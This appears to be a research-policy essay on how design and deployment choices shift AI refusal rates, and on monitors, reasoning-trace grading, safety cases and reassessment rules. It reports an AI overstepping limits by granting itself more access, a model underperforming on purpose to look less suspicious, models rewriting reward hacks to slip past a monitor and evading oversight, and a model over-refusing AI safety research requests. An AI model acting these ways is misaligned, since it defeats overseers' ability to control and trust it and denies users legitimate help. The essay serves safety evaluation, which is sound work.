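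Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. Their shared system card states which of the two each section's results come from, so readers can tell whether a result describes the product that most people use.

The effect of a system prompt also varies between models. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models with system prompts that were neutral, reminded the model about safety or encouraged it to use tools. Depending on the prompt, the rate of safe behaviour in tool calls ranged from 74% to 95% for a Claude model and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. Of the 18 differences between prompts, 16 remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Testing GPT-5.2 with one system prompt would be a poor way to predict how it behaves with another.

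Fu and colleagues varied both reasoning effort and context length for GPT-OSS-120B, using requests whose harmful purpose the model had to infer from the text. Averaged over the context lengths, safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, and more effort helped at every length. An operator who saw only the average across effort levels would not know that the model's responses were so much less often safe at low effort.

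### Open-ended audits

A fixed test can find problems only in the settings and requests that its designers chose. In an open-ended audit, an AI system decides what to investigate next. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran twenty auditor agents at once and collected their findings in one file. A model used these findings to propose twenty new lines of investigation, which another twenty agents pursued with access to everything found so far. Anthropic repeated this cycle about fifty times. It did the whole exercise twice, once for misaligned behaviour and once for questions about the model's welfare.

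The first of these audits linked weaker refusals in Opus 4.6 to low effort and disabled thinking, and added to the evidence about technical notation. A fixed set of plain requests run at the default setting would probably have missed both findings.

Each round of the audit follows up earlier findings, so the auditors spend more time where they have already found problems. This means the share of bad answers isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in use. The sensible next step is to test each finding in a controlled comparison with enough requests to measure the effect.

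Anthropic's main audit is closer to a fixed test. Its auditors work from about 770 written scenarios and make three attempts at each. They can change the system prompt or thinking budget, supply simulated tools, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. The scores come from around 100,000 queries, and Anthropic says the audit is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". If a failure occurs once in a million queries, 100,000 independent queries would have about a 10% chance of including it. The true chance could be lower because many of the queries concern the same scenario.

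A lab can test an audit by planting a problem for it to find. Anthropic trained models to sabotage its work, and its audit system identified them with the help of a human reviewer. The reviewer was needed because the scores alone did not separate some of the dangerous models from models that were merely erratic. To test an audit for design dependencies, a lab could weaken a model's refusals in one known combination, such as low effort with a browser, and check whether the audit finds the weakness.

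### Checking what graders read

Comparing finished models may not reveal that a grader was given their reasoning traces during training, because the damage could be small or affect only rare statements. It is better to look for the error in the training system itself.

Redwood Research proposes that someone read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. If a share f of the inputs contains a reasoning trace, the chance that n samples include at least one is

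1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as with Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | about 200 |
| 0.01%, the most that Anthropic first reported for Opus 4.6 | 1% | about 30,000 |

An hour or two of reading would almost certainly have turned up examples of the larger Anthropic error, if the reader knew to look for traces. Redwood Research suspects that unclear communication about this may have contributed to the problem. The same reading would nearly always have missed the smaller error.

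The 8% came from three kinds of task, so a lab that reads a few inputs from every training environment could find a faulty one even if it supplied a tiny share of the episodes. Redwood Research also suggests looking closely at the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where most of the smaller Opus 4.6 error occurred. The check is harder before a lab's first large training run, because the lab may not yet have a representative sample of its environments.

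The other proposal needs no human reader. A program takes a random training episode, alters only the reasoning trace and runs the reward code again. If the reward changes, the trace affected it. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so the program has to compare the change with the difference between two scores of an unaltered episode. The program can check a very large number of episodes, so it can find errors much rarer than 1 in 100.

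This method can miss a grader's access to the trace if the trace seldom changes its scores. In its review of OpenAI's investigation, Redwood Research points out that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of episodes even if neither receives the trace. An effect on 1% of episodes would be hard to distinguish from that. A lab could instead insert a random string into the trace and search the grader's input for it, which would show exposure even if the score didn't change.

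OpenAI's automatic search for trace grading found the affected GPT-5.4 models only after their release, but it can check new runs in time to correct them. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic could have noticed its error with a few person-hours of work, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but even if they are several times too low, the work is small compared with retraining a frontier model.

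### What internal probes add

Internal probes can reveal a change before it appears in the answers. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, an internal measure of power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful training data. When three-quarters of the data was harmful, the measure had moved 71% of the way to its value in the version trained only on harmful data, yet the answers with reasoning on still looked normal. Turning reasoning off revealed nearly the same change, so outside testers can recover much of this information without access to the model's internals.

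The readings did not reliably distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking measure, yet the model didn't become more self-interested. The additional shift from harmful content was about half as large. A lab that raised an alarm at every shift would stop many harmless updates, so Kaplan compared each model with one trained in the same way on correct data.

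A probe can also miss a drop in refusals, as it might have in the study of tools, where the models refused less even though they still detected harm internally. Probes are more useful for deciding where to test and explaining results than for replacing a count of what the model does.

### What the tests can miss

Automated judges make mistakes, and some matter more than others in a comparison. If a judge correctly recognises a share s of refusals and mistakes a share f of other answers for refusals, the measured refusal rate is

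R × s + (1 − R) × f.

When s and f are the same in both configurations, the judge can't create a false difference, but it multiplies a real one by s − f. With s at 98% and f at 10%, a true fall of 5 points is measured as 4.4 points. Kaplan is right that a judge can be useful in a comparison without being more capable than the model it judges.

A change that affects the judge's accuracy as well as the model can cause a serious error. Suppose the model refuses 95% of requests before and after an update but words its refusals differently afterward, so s falls from 98% to 93%. The measured refusal rate then drops by nearly 5 points, though the true rate is the same. Kadadekar found this sort of error when checking 63 apparent changes in outcome under different batch settings. Only 17 were real, and the rest came from automated scoring, for example when a model had rephrased a refusal.

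Human labels on a small sample can correct for this. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such a sample to estimate the judge's two error rates and adjusts the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. A lab that compares configurations should label some answers from each, since a judge that works well on chat may do worse on tool calls.

Dependencies are harder to find in models that recognise tests. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of simulated interactions, yet could tell which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and concluded that this awareness may modestly reduce bad behaviour in tests compared with real use.

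Comparisons between configurations can mislead if awareness of being tested lowers harm more in some than in others, and that awareness can vary with the settings. In Kaplan's experiments, the unmodified model mentioned being tested in 11–15% of its reasoning traces with no added examples, 39% after 100 correct medical exchanges and 75% after 100 harmful ones. If a model refuses less in a long, realistic desktop session, the cause may be the length, the desktop or the lack of signs that it is in a test. Drawing some test requests from real use, with users' permission, would make test awareness more similar across configurations.

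To vary some choices, such as the tokenizer or the reward scheme, a lab has to retrain the model. Ideally it would train each version several times, because chance differences between training runs can look like effects of the choice. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed gave similar answers, but their internal readings differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. Repeating a frontier training run is very expensive, and OpenAI did it for only one of its models with graded traces. Labs can more easily afford to repeat runs with small models, but the results may not hold for large ones.

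Finally, a lab can't deliberately vary a choice that nobody put on the list. Batching was such a choice until researchers looked for its effect on refusals. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the outcome had seemed to change with the batch conditions. With the standard software, 22 changed again, but none did with a setting that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model also varied between server instances, by up to about 3 points, which is as much as some of the changes the test was meant to detect.

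Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact system that will serve users, so that the test also covers choices the lab hasn't listed. Changes in a model's outputs may also give a quick warning that its refusals have changed. Across 15 models, those whose outputs changed more often under different batch conditions also tended to have less stable refusals, with a correlation of 0.91. A lab could run the same ordinary prompts before and after every engineering change, however minor, and repeat the full safety test whenever more outputs differ than expected from the null test.

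## Should labs rely on safety they did not design?

A lab can reasonably use a protection it did not design, but it should rely on one only if it knows what the protection depends on and when to test it again. Few people who work on AI safety would discard such a protection, but people in the field disagree about how much labs can rely on it, whether it is worth making sacrifices to keep, and how long a test of one model remains good evidence about the next.

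### Using a protection while it lasts

Korbak and colleagues want labs to treat readable reasoning as one layer of oversight among several, and OpenAI takes much the same approach to monitoring its models. The argument is strongest where the protection requires little extra effort. Reasoning models already write traces, so a lab that ignores them loses information and saves little work. Even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful, because the lab can have the model retry each flagged step, which takes little extra compute for many tasks.

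Suppose that a lab's other safeguards miss 10% of harmful actions and that a monitor reading the trace misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% of harmful actions escape both. Now let q be the chance that some later change has quietly made the traces useless. The share that escapes is then

0.10 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.30].

At q = 20% this comes to 4.4%, still less than half of what would escape without the monitor. These numbers are invented, but adding the monitor cannot make things worse as long as the lab changes nothing else.

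The lab may take more risks because it has the extra layer. With q at 20%, it ends up worse off than before if it cuts human review so far that the other safeguards miss more than about 23% (0.10 ÷ 0.44). Labs do reduce supervision when they trust a model more. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it often gave Claude Mythos Preview more access and less frequent human supervision than earlier models because the new model had proved more reliable. It described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them on harder climbs.

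The assumption that safeguards fail independently is also optimistic. Korbak and colleagues point out that most of the risk might come from a person or a model trying to evade the monitor, and whatever can evade one safeguard may be good at evading others.

Korbak and colleagues don't want labs to preserve today's reasoning traces unconditionally. A firm commitment never to train on the trace could rule out a better safety method, and they find it plausible, though far from clear, that such methods exist.

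### Discounting it until development is more reliable

Errors at Anthropic let its reward code see reasoning traces. Redwood Research concluded that a protection that depends on people not making a particular mistake is only as reliable as the process that prevents the mistake, and that Anthropic's process had failed more than once.

Similar errors could damage protections that matter more. If a lab accidentally trains a model on the tests that tempt it to misbehave, the model may learn to recognise them, and the lab will then overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere. If a monitoring system skips a small part of the traffic, a capable model might find the gap and use it. Redwood Research expects these failures to become more common as labs hand development work to AI systems, which tend to do well on work that someone might check and may neglect the rest.

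Anthropic partly agrees. Its April update lists errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think the errors posed a significant risk at Mythos Preview's capability level, but said the standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood Research did not take the incidents as representative of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk report relied little on reasoning traces. Redwood thought the company tried harder with the parts its safety argument depended on. This points to a weakness in discounting a protection, because a lab that gives it little weight has little reason to maintain it.

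Process errors also affect safeguards that labs design. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An unchecked classifier deserves no more trust than an unchecked accidental protection. Whether a lab designed a protection is therefore a poor guide to its reliability, although a designed one usually has a team responsible for it.

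Redwood Research sets no numerical standard for a reliable process, but labs can measure parts of one. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the component flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the detected examples to make them harder to catch. After one rewrite, all of them still counted as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic considers the ten-round test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against this monitor. That argument holds only if Anthropic also avoids doing so by accident, and Redwood Research worries that it might not.

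### Making the protection a goal

If a safety property is worth relying on, a lab can train for it directly, so that it has a test and someone responsible for the result. OpenAI did this when it trained its fast chat model to respond better to distress instead of sending those conversations to a slower reasoning model. Researchers have also trained models to write more informative reasoning traces.

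The main objection is that a model trained to pass a safety test may learn the test and not the behaviour, which would make the test results unreliable. Anthropic's correction of Mythos Preview shows one way to reduce this risk. During pilot use inside the company, early versions sometimes took excessive measures to finish a task, such as giving themselves more access. Anthropic added training environments that penalised this. Some began after the misbehaviour had happened, so that the model would learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. None of the environments rewarded the model for finishing the task, since that could have taught it to break the rules more discreetly.

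Anthropic also kept its training data separate from the simple test it used to refine the repair, and kept both separate from the audits and monitors it used to judge the final model. This resembles the usual division of data into training, validation and test sets. The method requires a good understanding of what caused the problem. Anthropic deliberately left some behaviours alone, including whistleblowing by the model, because it had not yet analysed their causes.

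Training for safety can also make a model refuse too much. One of Anthropic's models began to refuse requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between its safety datasets for agents, which had made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. Anthropic corrected the balance without training on any safety research requests.

Even a small rise in refusals of harmless requests can affect many people, because most users want nothing harmful. ThinkSafe, the method that cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests by 56 percentage points, also raised its refusals of harmless ones by 38.6 points. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Over a million requests, the method would prevent 560 harmful answers and cause about 386,000 needless refusals, or roughly 690 for each harmful answer prevented. (This assumes that the model would refuse ordinary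 requests as often as the harmless ones in the test, which probably overstates the number of needless refusals.) A lab might accept that ratio to prevent help with mass-casualty weapons but probably not to prevent insults, which is a reason to target specific harms rather than make the model more cautious in general.

Even when a lab deliberately sets a safety goal, its other choices can still affect whether it meets that goal. OpenAI, for example, found that a model upgrade worsened its results in long conversations about self-harm. But a lab with a deliberate goal at least has a test that can reveal the loss.

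### Accepting inability as evidence

A lab can also argue that its model is safe because it can't yet do the dangerous thing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes four arguments that a safety case can use, following earlier work by Clymer and colleagues.

| Argument | What the lab has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe |
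| Control | Other measures would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't choose to |
| Deference | A trusted AI system judges it to be safe |

The easiest safety argument to support is usually that the model can't cause the harm, because the lab doesn't need to know anything about the model's motives. Schulz observes that developers have mostly relied on this argument so far. The counterargument is that every improvement in the model weakens it, so the evidence should have an expiry date.

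In successive reports, Anthropic has narrowed its claims about what its models cannot do. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed broadly that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks and poor at deception on complex ones. It did not consider these claims sufficient on their own, and it was not highly confident that its tests had shown the model's full ability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, claimed that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed only that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without detection.

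| Report | Inability claimed | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Weak reliability and weak deception on complex tasks | Very low |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Unable to undermine the alignment assessment | Very low |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Unable to perform complex covert tasks reliably | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low |

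There is a precedent for limiting such a claim. METR noted in its 2025 review that Anthropic argued its conclusion about Opus 4 also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope.

### How Anthropic used inability in April 2026

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic could no longer say that its model lacked the necessary technical skills. It thought the model might be able to perform every task in its risk scenarios, such as copying itself out of the company's systems, if it had enough computation, no monitoring and repeated attempts. The April update therefore relies on the narrower claim that the model cannot do these things secretly and on the first attempt.

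Anthropic estimates risk from two factors:

risk = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

The model's limited ability to keep secrets lowers the estimated chances that it will attempt harm and that an attempt will go undetected. If it had a harmful goal but couldn't hide it, the alignment tests would probably have revealed the goal, so an attempt is unlikely. If it can't complete a complex task without revealing the task in its reasoning, monitoring would probably catch an attempt.

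One wrong assumption could therefore raise both factors together. Suppose that each is 1% if the model is bad at secrecy, which gives a risk of 0.01%. If the model is in fact good at secrecy, suppose that they are 10% and 50%, which gives 5%. A mere 1% chance that the assumption is wrong then raises the overall risk to about 0.06%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the case in which the assumption fails. (The figures are invented, and Anthropic also draws on other evidence, such as its experience with earlier models.)

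Evidence on opaque reasoning indicates that Mythos Preview gains little from computation it doesn't write down. Several tests provide evidence on secret keeping. In one of them, SHADE-Arena, the model is given hidden side tasks. Its 3.8% success rate may understate what it could do if it attempted only the tasks it was confident about. When Anthropic told it to act only if it was confident of success, the best prompt led it to attempt just one of the tasks, where it escaped detection about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate in another test, so the 35% could be a coincidence.

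Anthropic also gave models a password to protect while another AI system tried to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model could keep the password reliably, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. This inability counts as evidence of safety, but customers need models to protect confidential information and would want Anthropic to fix it. A team that made models better at keeping secrets could weaken part of the safety argument without knowing it.

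Another test measured whether models could perform a harmless action at a specific low rate. This ability matters because a model that misbehaved only once in thousands of opportunities could easily pass an audit. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, partly because it tended to second-guess itself when, by its own method, it should have acted. None of the models succeeded under more realistic conditions without an obvious source of randomness.

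These results could understate what models can do. In most of the secrecy tests, the secret was in the prompt, which probably makes it harder to hide than a goal acquired in training. Anthropic did no training aimed at these tasks, so the scores may be lower than the model could reach with training. The model might also underperform on purpose. In one transcript from a different test, Mythos Preview had several solutions that scored unfairly well and chose a worse one to look less suspicious. A version trained to refuse less did no better at the hidden side tasks, so ordinary refusals probably did not lower the scores.

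Anthropic concluded that it had "moderately strong evidence" that Mythos Preview couldn't perform complex covert tasks reliably. It also gave less weight than before to its experience with earlier models, because the capability gain over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains in previous releases. This is a sensible way to use a model's inability as evidence, but Anthropic didn't specify in the update a score at which the claim would no longer hold.

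Such a score would be easy to add. Suppose Anthropic had decided to stop relying on poor secrecy once undetected success in SHADE-Arena passed 10%. If each new generation added another 3.8 points, the next two would score 7.6% and 11.4%. If the score doubled each time, they would score 7.6% and 15.2%. In both cases, Anthropic could no longer use the argument for the second successor. Two measurements, at about 0% and 3.8%, can't establish a trend, but a rough forecast would at least help the company plan when to have another argument ready.

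### METR's reviews

METR tested the argument from outside by reviewing the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk from its models in July to be low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

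METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

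The reason for the agreement matters because it affects which other models the conclusion applies to. If good safeguards had made the risk low, the conclusion might also apply to a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards. A conclusion that depends on limited capability applies only to models with similar limits. Anthropic's report covered the situation on 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The review could still be right about the situation in July, but it was already a poor basis for decisions about the newest models.

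METR's reviews of the risk from automated research and development show how hard it can be to tell when an inability argument no longer holds. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much more extensive access to internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report, so readers comparing the two reports need to check which version each used.

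A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to show their limits. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

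A lab should therefore stop relying on an inability claim when the test behind it saturates, even if no other test has yet shown that the model is dangerous. Otherwise, the lab could keep citing an old result because it no longer has a test that could refute it.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, even over a period of months, it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk that people lose control of AI, and that companies don't normally make standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. An expiry date lets outsiders check whether the lab repeated the test when it said it would, though it doesn't solve the forecasting problem.

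### Writing a dependency into a safety case

A safety case can turn a hidden dependency into an explicit assumption. It can specify how the lab will measure whether the assumption still holds, what result would count as failure, and what the lab will do in that case. The lab should choose the failure threshold before it sees the result, so that it can't lower its standard to suit a finished model.

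Schulz's roadmap applies this approach to reasoning traces. In its proposed safety case, the lab first shows that the model can't do the dangerous task without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch the reasoning that makes the task possible. The trace can contain irrelevant or invented reasoning, as long as the model can't reason its way to the dangerous result without the monitor noticing.

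Suppose a lab wants to let an agent write code for the lab's own systems, and claims that the agent is unlikely to sabotage the code unnoticed. The claim covers one model version at medium reasoning effort, with a 200,000-token context window and access to function calls and a browser.

| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't carry out the sabotage without written reasoning | 150 sabotage tasks with written reasoning prevented | No successes | A person approves every code change |
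| The monitor catches sabotage that requires written reasoning | 200 attempts by an agent that knows about the monitor and has advice on evading it | At most 12 missed | Return to the previous model or settings |
| No grader saw the traces during training | A marker placed in traces from every training environment, followed by a search of the graders' inputs | Marker never found | Suspend the claim and investigate |

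The thresholds have a definite meaning. If a model fails all of n independent tasks, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 2% for 150 tasks. Twelve misses in 200 attempts put the monitor's true miss rate just below 10% at the same level of confidence. If u is the share of sabotage tasks that the agent can complete without written reasoning and m is the monitor's miss rate on the rest, the share of attempts that could succeed unnoticed is at most

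u + (1 − u) × m.

With u at 2% and m at 10%, the chance that a single success goes unnoticed is 11.8%. That may be too high if one success would be catastrophic, so the lab would need other safeguards. If the sabotage required five successes, each with an independent 11.8% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all five would go unnoticed would be about 0.002%. The case for safety is therefore much stronger for long plans than for single acts.

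The first measurement can be too high or too low. A model that can't use its trace may reason in its reply, which would make it seem more capable without written reasoning than it is. Tests can also underestimate this ability, because models gain a little from meaningless filler text and may underperform on purpose. For the second measurement, Schulz wants testers to give the agent every kind of help that a prompt can provide, including strategies for hiding its reasoning and unmonitored space to plan in. A model in wide use will probably come across such advice anyway.

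The third assumption is the least secure. Models can learn to evade a monitor completely with enough reinforcement learning against it. Nobody can yet rigorously compare the pressure in experiments that show this with the pressure in ordinary training, so finding no exposed traces is reassuring but not conclusive.

The lab should also record when the claim expires. In this example, that could be after 90 days, with a new model version or when any listed setting changes, whichever comes first. An engineer who wanted to lower the default effort to save money would then know that the change affects a safety claim. The list should also include architecture, because the argument assumes that frontier models will keep reasoning in text. Schulz set up prediction markets on whether they will, and points out that ordinary chatbots dominated the field for only two years before reasoning models replaced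 them.

The lab should plan a response it would really carry out, because safety commitments can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main framework for managing catastrophic risk. Calvin says this version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise to take a small step, such as restoring an old effort setting, is more credible than a promise to withdraw a profitable model.

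### What triggers a new assessment

Most current rules require a new assessment when a model becomes more capable. Many of the changes that weaken refusals would probably not trigger one, because they often save money or simplify a product without making the model more capable.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. It also calls for further discussion between reports when a model is significantly more capable, as in the April update on Mythos Preview. Version 2 dealt more explicitly with small changes that add up, requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computation with better methods) or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

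The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as adding significant new features, if an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies as a result. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

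The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering design dependencies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the voluntary code, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. They must also update their report on the model if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined that justification. One example is a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do or what its surroundings allow it to do. The code lists further training, access to additional tools and increased inference compute as possible causes. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish reassessing the model before releasing the change.

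California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

None of these rules mentions tokenizers, context length or default effort settings by name. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

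| Change | EU code | Company frameworks | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokenizer | Only if the model's capabilities or behaviour change materially | Usually only as part of a new model | If the model is new or the developer considers it substantially modified |
| Longer context window | Probably, if it materially extends what the model can do | If it brings a significant gain in capability | The developer decides |
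| Higher default effort | Yes, if the effect is material | If it brings a significant gain in capability | Probably not |
| Lower default effort | Only if the model's tendencies change materially | Probably not | Probably not |
| New tool interface | Yes, if the effect is material | Yes at OpenAI, if earlier reports no longer apply; elsewhere, if capability rises enough | The developer decides |

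The clearest gap is a reduction in the default effort setting. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 complied with harmful requests more often at low effort, but lowering the default would probably not trigger an assessment under the company frameworks because it would reduce the model's capability. The EU code could cover the change because it mentions propensities, but only if the company measures refusals at the new setting and considers the change material.

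A new tokenizer normally comes with a new model, as it did with Claude Opus 4.7, so the lab assesses the model anyway. But none of the rules requires the lab to compare refusals before and after the tokenizer change, and a general assessment might not reveal how the change affected them.

The rules also mainly cover catastrophic or systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. They would often not cover a model that started refusing fewer requests for help with ordinary fraud, or responding worse to people in distress, however large the change.

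A large developer could itself close part of the gap by stating in its SB 53 framework that it will treat a change of tools, context length or default reasoning effort as substantial if it reduces refusals of catastrophic requests by more than a set amount. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so this would make an internal testing practice a public obligation.
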